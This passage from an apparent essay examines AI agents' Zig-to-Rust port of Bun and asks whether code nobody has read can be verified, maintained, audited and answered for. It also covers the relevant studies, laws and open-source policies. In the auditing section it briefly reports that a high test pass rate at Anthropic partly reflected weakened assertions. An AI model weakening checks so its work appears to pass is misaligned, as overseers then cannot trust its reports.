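| zlib, rewritten in Lean | decompression restores the original data | Claude | minimal guidance |
| 486 short C programs | each Rust translation is faithful | agents, in 24 minutes on average | limits on the inputs |
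| 123 open-source libraries | no crash on inputs under 64 MB | Claude | existing fuzzing tests |
| Signal test program | the main cryptographic protections | agents, in four weeks | the properties to prove, and review of about 1% of the codebase |

The figures for seL4 come from *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The seL4 proof is still the most ambitious in the table for its size, because it covers everything the program does.

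Other projects also vary in how much of the work people do. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer's account, praises Claude's proofs but adds that it needed a human "project manager". *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports more than 1,200 theorems about three real programs, produced with almost no human labour, and bugs found in a drone's autopilot. Finding the bugs is useful whatever the theorems are worth, but someone would have to read the 1,200 statements to learn what they guarantee. Microsoft's engineers rewrote the company's main cryptographic library in Rust and verify the code as programmers wrote it, using a tool that converts safe Rust to Lean. This avoids the problem with Etcd, where the model was separate from the code.

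### Proofs that nobody reads

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of proving programs correct in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians often publish faulty proofs, and that a written proof is only the start of people's confidence in a theorem. Colleagues then read the proof, explain it to students, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. Proofs about programs would never earn that kind of trust, they argued, because they are too long and dull for anyone to read or discuss. The three also expected the specification of any real program to be about as long and messy as the program, and to change as often.

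Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proofs about programs, called an early version of the article "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". He thought programmers could keep proofs short by developing them together with the code. The agents' proofs are long, so a better reply today is that a computer can do part of the readers' job. It can find steps that don't follow, without the lapses of a bored reader. The mathematician Peter Scholze spent much of 2019 on a difficult proof and still had "some small lingering doubts". A team led by Johan Commelin then checked it in Lean and found only minor things to correct, which gave Scholze confidence that his own careful reading had not. According to Lean's presentation, the team checked the proof without fully understanding it.

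Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove the theorem. Nobody will read all of those lines, but the theorem's statement fits on one line, and mathematicians have understood it for centuries.

The 1979 argument is still strong for programs like browsers and payroll systems, whose specifications don't fit on one line. People trusted seL4 and CompCert partly for the reasons De Millo and colleagues gave. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that other researchers reviewed both systems, built on them and found bugs in them. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, which is far more than experts can examine in that way. He wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified".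 People now have to read specifications and definitions instead of proofs, and those readers need to know what the program is for.

The need for this kind of check has also grown since 1979. Gavran (2026) writes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that AI agents "leave a hole in our understanding of the programs they write". De Millo and colleagues compared proofs with programs that somebody understood, but when nobody has read a port, the alternative to an unread proof may be unread code with no proof.

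They also warned that people who believe a program is proved correct tend to remove its other safeguards, which makes any failure worse. Google removed the sandboxes around its image decoding after moving it to Rust, relying on a much weaker guarantee than a full proof.

### Proofs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He accepted that a proof's validity doesn't depend on who has read it, but argued that a proof is about an abstract machine that follows its rules perfectly, while programs run on physical machines. People can only find out by observation whether a particular chip behaves like the abstract machine, so Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a running computer will do.

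James Fetzer's 1988 paper "Program Verification: The Very Idea" argued that a proof cannot guarantee how a program will behave on a physical machine. Ten computer scientists wrote an angry letter to the journal that published it, complaining that he had attacked a claim nobody in their field made. Engineers who calculate whether a bridge will stand also assume that the steel is as strong as the supplier promised, and they test the steel separately. Proofs about programs likewise rest on a list of assumptions, which people can test once for all the programs that run on the same chip.

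Recent work has shortened the list of things people have to trust. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program in machine code for ordinary PC processors. Because the proof covers the instructions the processor runs, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced them. A login program altered by Thompson's trick would fail such a proof if the specification covered who may log in. The proof still relies on a model of the processor and of Linux, as do Anthropic's proofs.

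Fetzer was right that such models can be wrong. In 2014, researchers showed that a program can flip bits in memory it has no access to by rapidly reading neighbouring memory many thousands of times. This works because the memory cells are so close together that they disturb each other electrically. A password check with a flawless proof could still let in someone with the wrong password if another program on the same machine flipped the bit that records whether the password was right. Someone who read every line of the password check would miss this too.

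## Maintaining code that nobody has read

Tests and proofs concern a program as it is today, but its owners keep changing it for years to correct faults, add features and adapt to new hardware or new tax rules. Maintainability is how easily the people responsible for a program can make these changes. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition in the international standard ISO 25010, which divides maintainability into five parts: modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. All five are properties of the program, so the list doesn't cover whether the owner still employs anyone who knows it.

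That omission matters because a program can be easy to read and still hard to change. Suppose a payroll program waits four seconds before it sends the month's payments to the bank. Anyone can read the line that makes it wait, but a maintainer who wants to speed up the program can't tell from that line whether it's safe to delete. Perhaps the bank's computer once rejected files that arrived too soon, or a programmer added the delay for a test in 2009 and forgot to remove it. The maintainer needs to know the reason to change the line safely, and it may not be written down anywhere.

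### Programming as theory building

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave the classic account of this kind of knowledge in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that programmers mainly produce their own understanding of a program, which he called a theory, and that the code and documents are secondary. Programmers who have this theory can explain how the program relates to the world it serves and why each part is the way it is, and they can see how a new demand fits into the existing design.

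One of his examples is a compiler. The group that wrote it gave a second group the annotated code, full documentation and personal advice to help them extend it to a slightly larger language. In several important places, the second group ignored what the design already offered and proposed patches that would have ruined it. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the design. Other programmers later took over without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

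Naur said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program may still run and give useful results, and its owners notice the death only when they ask for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He thought that a new team could not rebuild the theory from code and documents alone, and would usually do better to discard the program and solve the problem afresh.

Naur's evidence was thin, two cases from his own experience, and "could not" is too strong, since new people have taken over plenty of programs from authors who left. But they usually do it slowly, by making small changes and having someone correct them, which fits his view that people acquire a theory of a program by working on it.

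A translation's effect on the theory depends on who held it before. If the programmers who wrote an old payroll program retired long ago, the program was already dead in Naur's sense, and having agents translate it neither removes nor restores anyone's knowledge. If the programmers are still there, as Sumner was, a literal translation keeps most of the design that their theory is about, while an idiomatic one replaces more of it.

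Even a literal translation involves decisions that nobody had to make before. Bun's agents worked out how long the memory for every field of every data structure stays valid. Those answers are part of the theory of the Rust program. Sumner read the resulting table but didn't do the reasoning behind it, which is roughly the position Naur's second group was in.

Naur advised the new team to start afresh because its members would build a theory while writing the program. Fast translation also makes this advice look more practical. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded from Bun's port that the team could move to almost any language in a week or two, and that "Rust is expendable." But if agents write the new program, the team doesn't build that theory.

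### The dispute over Bun's maintainability

Sumner chose a literal translation so that his team would still recognise Bun, and he reports that the Rust feels very similar to the Zig to him and the team. As evidence, he prints the matching Zig and Rust functions that handle names declared twice in a JavaScript program.

Even that pair differs slightly. The Zig function receives a whole scope, which is Bun's record of the names visible in one part of a program, while the Rust function receives only the scope's kind. The likely reason is Rust's borrowing rules, since passing one small value is easier than passing a reference to a structure that other code may need to change. A programmer who knew the Zig code would easily follow the Rust, but might not know why the function had changed or what would happen if someone changed it back.

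A larger difference is how the two languages release memory. In Zig, programmers write an instruction wherever memory needs to be released, so a reader can see it. Rust releases memory automatically, and nothing in the code marks where. Sumner acknowledges that Bun gives up visible control flow in exchange for making it impossible for programmers to forget the instruction. Someone who knows only the Zig code has to learn where Rust releases memory.

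Familiarity with the original code can also mislead a maintainer. The bug that turned "oxfmt" into "oxfmtr" came from a Rust call that looks almost the same as the Zig call it replaced. In Zig, Bun replaced the colour markers in a message at compile time, before it inserted the package name. The Rust function received the finished message and looked for markers in all of it, including the package name. That name carried an invisible link ending in a backslash, which broke the marker next to it and left a stray "r" on the screen. A Zig programmer would have been right about nearly everything in this function except the order of the two steps.

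Sumner's best evidence is a set of memory leaks that the team fixed in Rust. The last Zig version leaked memory every time it bundled a project. The team had tried to fix such leaks in Zig but never merged the attempt, because without automatic cleanup it was hard to be confident that the change was right. By the ISO definition, this part of Bun became more maintainable, even if the team knows the new code less well.

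Critics answer that the port left Bun's old problems in place. Kelley says Bun's team rushed from feature to feature and left the Zig code with a great deal of technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder), including "hacks on top of hacks" and misused assertions. A literal translation copies those shortcuts. A contributor to Ziggit, a forum for Zig programmers, adds that the figure usually quoted for the port's cost, about $160,000, is misleading. The contributor argues that a traditional rewrite would have produced idiomatic Rust, while Bun's team spent the money adding to its technical debt and will have to spend more to remove it.

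The point about price is fair, because Sumner's figure only covers work up to the merge and he says there is more to refactor. "Deeper" is harder to defend, because the port added some technical debt, such as thousands of unsafe blocks and at least one forgotten placeholder number, but also removed some, such as the leaks.

Kelley also asks about compilation speed, which matters because maintainers compile after every small change. He can build the Zig compiler, which is about as large as Bun was, from scratch in 16 seconds and rebuild it after an edit in 90 milliseconds. Sumner's article doesn't give these times for Bun in Rust.

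Liu objects that tidying the code before the release would improve its quality without improving anyone's understanding of it, and that a program no one on the team has fully read remains "a black box to its maintainers". AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defends the port as serious engineering, citing the porting guide, the trial on three files and the adversarial reviewers. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Sumner relied on a single prompt, but it concerns how agents made the code and doesn't address Liu's question of who will understand it when it fails.

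The two sides predict different things, so measurements could settle much of the dispute:

| What to measure | If Sumner is right | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person needs to trace a fault that spans many files | about the same as in the Zig | longer, and growing as the Rust moves away from the Zig |
| Time before a programmer who never saw the Zig can make a sound change | about the same as before | much longer |
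| Share of repairs that later need another repair | steady or falling | rising |
| Work after one of the original authors leaves | continues much as before | slows sharply in the parts that person knew |

The second row is the most useful, because Sumner's claim covers only people who already understood the Zig code. Five people signed the announcement of Bun 1.4, and all the members of a group that small can be replaced within a few years.

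Nobody has published these figures. Liu imagined a baffling crash about six months after the merge, which would have been mid-November 2026, but the release notes give only the number of repairs, not the hours each one took. They do show that Bun has kept changing. Jarred and colleagues list support for Playwright, a tool that controls web browsers, among the new features in 1.4, and Bun's JavaScript engine now uses a different memory allocator, the component that assigns and reclaims memory. Allam reports that Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies, has removed its older JavaScript software from its new Bun containers and runs everything there on Bun 1.4.4.

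So the program works well enough for a business to depend on it, and people or agents can still make deep changes to it. Because agents now propose most of the changes, the release record can't show how much of that ability people have.

### What the experiments measured

No controlled study has yet tested how well people maintain a large program that agents translated. The closest experiments concern new code or small repairs.

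Borg and colleagues ran a two-stage experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first stage, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of the resulting programs at random and had to extend it without AI. The researchers measured how long this took and scored the finished code, giving lower scores to code with patterns known to make it hard to follow. Neither the time nor the score differed significantly according to whether the first developer had used AI. The median time in the first stage was 30.7% shorter with AI, so AI seemed to speed up the first developer's work without making the next developer's harder.

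This is good news about code that people write with AI, but it provides little evidence about Naur's worry. Everyone in the second stage was new to the program and nobody could ask its author anything, so the experiment compared only the program texts and could not detect a loss of knowledge in people's heads. The first-stage developers also used the assistants of late 2024, which mostly completed lines or answered questions, so the developers must have seen much of the code as it appeared.

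*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and 1,380 matched projects that had not. It compared how the two groups changed over months, so that a trend affecting all projects would cancel out.

| Outcome | Average change after adopting Cursor | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
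| Commits | +2.6% | no |
| Lines added | +28.6% | yes |
| Warnings from tools that look for likely faults | +30.3% | yes |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0% | no |
| Complexity of the code | +41.6% | yes |

The gain in speed was significant only in the first two months, but the increases in warnings and complexity lasted. Most of these increases came from growth in the code, since larger programs have more of both. With size held constant, warnings no longer rose significantly, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects.

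He et al. found that more complex projects later grew more slowly, but they estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain in speed from Cursor. They think the gain faded because many developers got frustrated and stopped using the tool. Half the projects had no more than three contributors, only 24 were mainly in Rust, and all of them adopted Cursor by March 2025, when agents were far weaker than those that translated Bun.

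For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three open-source projects judge 296 code changes by AI agents. The changes were attempted repairs from a well-known benchmark, which counts a repair as successful if it passes the project's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Because maintainers are not perfectly consistent, the researchers also had them judge human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and corrected for the ones they rejected.

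Some rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and others were poorly written. The agents had one attempt and received no comments, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, these maintainers applied standards that the tests didn't contain, and a port that agents revise until the tests pass may never be reviewed by anyone who applies those standards.

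*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an Anthropic study by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, tested what programmers learn while working with AI. Fifty-two programmers, mostly junior, worked on two tasks that required a Python library none of them knew, and half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The programmers with the assistant were not significantly faster at the tasks either.

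People who handed the whole task to the assistant learned little, while those who asked it for explanations, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood, did much better. The groups were small and people chose their own methods, so the stronger programmers may have been the ones who asked better questions. But the pattern suggests that a team could learn a translated program by spending time questioning the agents about it.

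Newer results point the same way, though they are less directly about maintaining code. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that none of this proves AI is eroding skill on a large scale, because companies record what their employees produce with AI but rarely measure what they can do without it.

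Bun's team is in that position. Its output is public, but outsiders can't tell how well any member could handle the Rust code unaided.

### Leaving the maintenance to agents

Perhaps it doesn't matter how well human maintainers would cope with code that nobody has read. An agent can read a hundred files in the time a person takes to open a few, and it can reread them whenever it needs to. If agents can answer questions about a program and change it correctly, its owner may not need a person who already understands it.

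Part of Bun already works this way. A fuzzer runs around the clock on all of Bun's parsers, which read JavaScript, style sheets and settings files. When the fuzzer finds a fault, Claude writes a test that reproduces it and proposes a fix, which a person reviews. By July the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed changes.

OpenAI has gone further with a product for its own staff. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that people wrote none of the product's code and may review changes but don't have to. The program has about a million lines, counting tests, documents and internal tools. Three engineers, later seven, directed OpenAI's agent Codex from August 2025. In five months they merged around 1,500 pull requests, and they estimate that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

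The engineers organised the project so that Codex could understand it. Codex can't use decisions made in meetings or chats, so they had these written into files stored with the code. They first tried one long instruction file, but it went out of date and took up space Codex needed for the task. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to the other documents. A separate agent looks for documents that no longer match the code. Automatic checks reject any change that breaks the design, for instance by letting a lower layer of the program depend on a higher one.

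This is close to an attempt to write down Naur's theory. He doubted that anyone could do it completely, and his second group of compiler writers failed despite good documentation. But they didn't have a machine that rejected patches that broke the design. A rule enforced this way can keep a structure intact even when the programmer or agent doesn't know why it exists. It can't help with a demand that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, such as one that requires a different structure.

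The code also decayed over time. Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the program, including bad ones. For a while the team spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and this still wasn't enough. They then wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents regularly find and fix violations. People can check most of these fixes in under a minute. Lopopolo says the method has worked so far, but that nobody knows whether such a program will stay coherent over years. He works for the company that sells Codex, but his account of the Friday cleanups is unflattering to the product.

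Bun's team starts from a harder position than OpenAI's, whose program was new and had its rules from early on. Bun is a translation of code that people developed over five years, and they never wrote down many of the reasons for their decisions. If agents copy the patterns around them, they will copy the Zig habits and unsafe blocks that the port carried over, unless someone tells them not to.

Other researchers have measured similar decay. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), Gabriel Orlanski and colleagues gave agents 20 programming problems whose requirements grew in stages, so they had to keep extending their own code. The code became more repetitive in about 90% of the runs, and its complexity became more concentrated in a few overgrown functions in 80%. Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved their initial code but didn't stop the decline. The models were older than today's and lacked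 the checks and regular cleanup that OpenAI uses.

Agents seem to struggle with messy code for much the same reasons people do. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), Borg and colleagues had language models tidy 5,000 short Python files, then tested whether each file still did the same thing. The models broke fewer of the files that scored well on a measure designed for human readers. So owners probably don't have to choose between code for people and code for agents, and those who want agents to maintain a port have a practical reason to clean it up. However, the files came from programming contests and were tiny compared with Bun.

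In a large project, proposed changes can also pile up faster than anyone can decide on them. Shortly before the release of Bun 1.4, Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests, compared with 441 for React, a far more widely used project. GitHub advises keeping the number below 1,000. Some of Bun's requests may have been duplicates or bad ideas, but nobody had accepted or rejected them, and agents had made it much easier to propose a change than to decide on one.

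### When the agent fails, changes or disappears

Agents will sometimes fail to find a fault, and then a person has to find it. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this problem in factories and other automated plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the hardest cases, which it can't handle, when they have less practice than before. If agents do all the ordinary maintenance on a port, the first fault that an engineer has to trace alone will be one the agents couldn't find, in code the engineer has never worked on.

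An agent can also be confidently wrong, as Claude was about the crash in Vendetect, and it can get worse without its users changing anything. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained that faults in its systems had intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September of that year. Users complained, but the company's evaluations did not clearly detect the problem, and engineers took weeks to sort out the overlapping causes. A team whose people know the program has a chance of noticing that the repairs have become strange, but a team that relies on the same model to write and review them might not.

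Companies also withdraw models. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users of an earlier model, also called Codex, three days' notice that it would shut the model off. After protests, it kept the model available to researchers. Today a customer could usually move to another company's model within a day, and the new model could read the same code, tests and documents. The customer would lose less than when a human expert leaves with unwritten knowledge, because an agent keeps little that isn't in the files.

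A replacement model can maintain the code only if the files contain the information it needs. OpenAI's engineers wrote their instructions for Codex, even putting advice for the agent in the error messages of their checks, and another model might follow them less well. Some owners also couldn't switch models easily. A ministry, for example, may be allowed to use only one approved supplier, and a dispute over price or export rules could cut it off from that supplier.

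Owners can find out how dependent they are on agents before any of this happens. Once a month, a team could have one member repair a real fault without an agent and record how long it takes. If the repair times keep growing, the team is losing its ability to maintain the program on its own.

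## Auditing AI-written code and answering for it

A maintainer who is puzzled by part of a port can ask a colleague about it. A regulator, an insurer or a customer usually can't, and has to work from the records the team kept. Auditability is how well such an outsider can find out:

- what the program does;
- how it came to be;
- who approved it.

Publishing the code mainly helps people see what the program does. Anyone can read Bun's Rust code, but most of its lines don't show what instructions an agent was following when it wrote them. A bank, however, could keep its payment program secret from the public and still show an auditor the code and every record of how it was made. Auditing also differs from review before release, in which reviewers decide whether to accept a change. An auditor may arrive five years later, after a failure, and need to know what the reviewers saw.

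### What to keep from a translation

An auditor of a program written by people would start with the code, its change history and its tests. A translation by AI agents needs further records, because the reason for a line may lie in the old program, the agents' instructions or the habits of one model. *Lessons learned* (michaellady, 2026) reconstructed many of these records from the development branch of Bun's port two days after the merge. AI agents did part of the analysis, and michaellady had to withdraw a claim that a major fix was missing, so its details need some caution. But it also reproduces several of the original documents.

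| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | What became of it in Bun's port |
|---|---|---|
| Old source | what each new function was meant to do | still in the project's history |
| Porting guide, table of memory lifetimes, agents' instructions | which rules the agents worked from | on the development branch, but deleted from the main code |
| Model version | which other programs may contain the same mistakes | a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 |
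| Change history | when a line appeared and what it replaced | thousands of commits on the branch, one in the main history |
| Test results | what worked on the day of the merge | charted by Sumner for 135 builds |
| Approval | whom to ask | Sumner merged the port, and no other person approved it |

GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so Sumner's reading of the code left no approval on record.

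Some records are in the code itself. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes a rule from the porting guide that told agents to leave a note wherever they had rearranged code to satisfy Rust's borrowing rules, so that people comparing the two versions wouldn't be confused. By michaellady's count, the merged code contained 5,922 porting notes and another 3,376 comments marking unfinished or doubtful translations. The guide also called for a status summary at the end of every file, but no automatic check enforced this, and only one of the 1,448 files still had one.

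Agents had also audited the port before the merge. One audit listed 26 places where the Zig and Rust versions differed in structure, four of them high-risk. Another looked for faults that arise because Rust's compiler assumes that nothing else will touch the data while a reference that allows changes is in use. The compiler may therefore keep a copy of a value instead of fetching it again, but in Bun, JavaScript code could call back into the program and change the value in the meantime. The audit started from 277 suspicious places and confirmed 23 faults in the machine code. In one, a loop that should have waited for a condition checked it only once and could then run forever. michaellady concluded that the team had repaired all but one of the 23.

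The team deleted both audits from the main code just before merging. Removing working notes is routine, and the branch still has them, but someone who reads only Bun's main history would never learn that these faults existed or that one may have survived. michaellady would have kept the lists and crossed out the finished items, which would have taken the team almost no effort.

An auditor also needs the history of the tests, because the totals alone can mislead. At Anthropic, a high pass rate partly reflected weakened assertions. In the last days before Bun's merge, the team changed the test for deeply nested settings files, which the Rust version had failed because it read the whole file. michaellady cites this as one sign that the tests kept changing. The change looks reasonable, but an outsider would need both versions of the test and the reason for the change to judge it.

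Finally, an auditor has to know that the program people run came from the code in the archive. If a build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, byte for byte. Building XZ Utils from its public repository would have produced a different file from the one with the backdoor. A build server can also attach provenance, a cryptographically signed statement of the source version and tools used. Willison searched Claude Code for Rust file names and showed that it ran the port of Bun, but the search didn't show which version of Bun's code he had.

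### Tracing three faults

The hot reloading regression shows how an auditor could use these records together. The auditor would start with the symptom, a web page that stops updating in release builds, and trace it to the Rust line where `debug_assert!` wraps the call that adds the file. The matching Zig line is correct, so the translation introduced the fault.

The agent was probably following the porting guide. The copy that michaellady recovered has an entry instructing agents to replace Bun's `assert` with `debug_assert!`, with no warning about assertions that have side effects. The reviewing agents had orders to check the Rust against the same guide, so the rule gave them a reason to approve the line. This is an inference, because `debug_assert!` is the usual equivalent and an agent might have chosen it without any rule.

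The limit on long file names, by contrast, came from a placeholder number that an agent used. The same repair also fixed a third fault, already present in the Zig code, that let the program go past the end of a list.

| Fault | Likely origin | Where to look for more like it |
|---|---|---|
| Hot reloading fails | a rule in the porting guide | every other assertion that also does some work |
| Too little room for long file names | an agent's stand-in number | other comments that put work off until later |
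| The program goes one place past the end of a list | the original Zig | the last Zig version, which some people may still use |

Knowing a mistake's origin is useful mainly because of the last column. A team that repaired only the `debug_assert!` line would fix hot reloading but might leave the same mistake elsewhere. The origin also matters for responsibility. Sumner had read the guide, so a person had at least seen the rule, but there is no sign that anyone read the stand-in number before users hit the limit.

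### When the model can't repeat its work

To test whether the guide's rule caused the hot reloading fault, an auditor could have the model translate the same file a hundred times with the rule and a hundred times without it. If the fault appeared in 90 of the translations with the rule and 15 of those without it, the rule would be a likely cause. But the auditor still couldn't be sure that the rule caused the fault in the translation that ended up in Bun, because that translation might have gone wrong anyway.

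A single repetition would prove even less. A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, and even with the randomness switched off, tiny rounding differences on busy servers can change the result. Bun's 64 agents also affected each other's work, so an exact repetition would need the same timing.

The auditor may not have access to the model that wrote the code. Sumner used a version that Anthropic had not released, and Gergely reports that US export controls prevented anyone from using the released version for a time in the summer of 2026. The auditor can ask a newer model why a line is there, but that model took no part in the work, so its answer is only a fresh interpretation of the code.

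A log of what each agent read and wrote would avoid much of this trouble. Without anyone rerunning the model, it could show whether the agent had the rule in its input when it wrote the line. The logs needn't be expensive to keep. Sumner reports 690 million tokens (short pieces of text) of output. At roughly four characters each, that is less than three gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The log would still not show why the model followed the rule, and a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its choice.

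These problems concern how the program was produced. Testers can more easily establish what it does, because once the Rust code is in the archive, they can build it with an ordinary compiler and run it as often as they like.

### What the law requires

Aviation has the strictest of the rules discussed here. For the three most critical levels of aircraft software, DO-178C calls for a documented two-way link between each detailed requirement and the code that implements it. It also calls for links between requirements and tests. The standard dates from 2011 and doesn't mention language models, but it covers all the software in the aircraft, including AI-written code.

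Tracing every line of the translation back to the old program wouldn't be enough. If an auditor asks why a Rust function waits four seconds and is told that the C function did, the auditor still doesn't know which requirement calls for the wait. Engineers also have to remove dead code, which literal translations tend to copy. Owners of old software without written requirements would therefore have to work out those requirements before agents' output could qualify, however faithful the translation was.

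The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) applies much more widely, to most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It makes the manufacturer responsible for the product, whoever or whatever wrote the code. Manufacturers must assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and test and review their security regularly. They must also keep technical documentation for at least ten years. Since September 2026, they have had 24 hours to report a vulnerability after learning that attackers are using it. Most of the other duties begin in December 2027.

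The Act thus covers AI-written code but doesn't require anyone to read that code. A manufacturer could presumably carry out the security reviews with fuzzers and AI reviewers. It must also list at least the main components of each product in a software bill of materials. A port by agents would look the same there as a program written by hand, but the records of models and prompts that Aitel and Geer recommend would show the difference. They also argue that existing security frameworks, such as that of the US standards institute NIST, assume predictable human coders and clear accountability. The Cyber Resilience Act partly avoids that problem by making the manufacturer accountable even if no human coder is.

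Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but not translating code, so the article doesn't apply to Claude's work on Bun. It doesn't apply to Bun itself either, because Bun isn't an AI system.

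If agents ported a hiring system's software, Article 14 would cover that system. But the article protects the role of the people who monitor the system's recommendations about applicants, and they may never see its source code. The Act's requirements for technical documentation come closer to addressing provenance. The provider must describe how it developed the system, including its use of pre-trained tools from other companies, and a translating agent would arguably count as such a tool.

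### What open-source projects require

Some open-source projects go further than the law and require a person to read the code. The Linux kernel's rules on AI-assisted contributions, *AI Coding Assistants*, require the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rules to a meeting in late 2025, where maintainers agreed that human accountability was not negotiable. The developer who offered to write the rules down did not promise to enforce them.

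LLVM, the project behind the compilers for Rust and many other languages, has a similar policy. Contributors must read everything a model wrote for them before asking anyone else to, and they should be able to answer questions about it. *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* says LLVM adopted the rule after a rise in low-quality AI-assisted submissions during 2025.

Sumner could not have submitted Bun's port under either standard, because he read only part of it. The comparison is a little unfair to him, since these rules protect volunteers from strangers who send them code and disappear, whereas Bun's team has to maintain its own port. But the maintainers of two major software projects evidently think that contributors can't properly answer for code they haven't read.

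Other projects refuse AI-written code. Kant (2025), commenting on LLVM's draft in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, points to the much stricter policy of QEMU, a program that imitates one computer on another. In 2025, QEMU began declining contributions believed to contain AI output because it was unclear whether anyone could certify where such code came from, though it has a procedure for exceptions. The Zig project, whose language Bun abandoned, also bans AI-written contributions.

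The Linux kernel's rules also called for an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and the model version. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled on the developers' mailing list that the line was meant to help maintainers find the affected changes if a court ruled against a model over copyright, or if a model proved prone to a certain kind of security fault. He doubted that many people were complying. About 5% of the changes in an upcoming version carried the line, and he thought a rule that everybody ignored was "less than useful".

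Christian Brauner, another maintainer, objected that the line gave AI companies free advertising. Corbet's patch *coding-assistants* (2026) proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", as Brauner had suggested, and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines. Brauner's reply on the mailing list (2026) includes a colleague's suggestion to record how much people relied on the model, with a mock entry for submitters who have "no clue" what any of their code does. Brauner preferred to drop the general rule and let each part of the kernel decide.

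Knowing the model's name may not be very useful for a ten-line repair, since a maintainer can read the repair. It is much more useful for a port, where one model has written a million lines and any of its habits could appear in hundreds of places.

By November 2026, the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* also set out how an AI assistant should find and fix bugs. The assistant must try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, test its fix, and state plainly what it couldn't build or test. It must never send anything itself, so a person always decides whether to submit the result.

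### Answering for code nobody has read

To answer for code can mean explaining it, repairing it or bearing the consequences when it fails. Sumner has shown that people can explain and repair code they may never have read before it failed. His article clearly explains several of the port's regressions, and his team fixed all 19. But someone had already noticed each of these faults, and Sumner could not have explained beforehand what a function nobody had read would do.

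People often sign for work they haven't checked in detail. Since 2002, US law has required chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, though they don't check every invoice. They also certify that the company has controls for bringing errors to their attention. Sumner's case for merging similarly relied on checks of the process and a partial reading of the code.

The comparison with a chief executive signing company accounts supports signing for unread code if the signer has good evidence about the process. But the executive relies on accountants who understood the entries they made. They can explain those entries a year later and refuse to make false ones, and they can lose their jobs or go to prison for making them. An AI agent can't be held responsible in this way, and once its session ends, it can explain its work only from the files and logs. The person who signs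 for a port therefore carries responsibility that a company would normally spread over many people.

OpenAI has made a sweeping promise of this kind. In *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*, Nicholson (2025) describes an event where OpenAI engineer Aaron Friel had agents rewrite Bazel Diff from Kotlin to Rust in about 12 hours. Bazel Diff works out which parts of a project need rebuilding. The agents kept a plan that people could follow, and a "watchdog" agent compared the work with the requirements. Nicholson presents this way of working as keeping humans "fully accountable for every line that ships".

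Lopopolo's team at the same company built a product of about a million lines for which human review was optional. Both accounts can be true only if people can be accountable for a line without having read it. The promise then means that people at OpenAI will deal with the consequences, which has some value to a customer but is much weaker than LLVM's rule.

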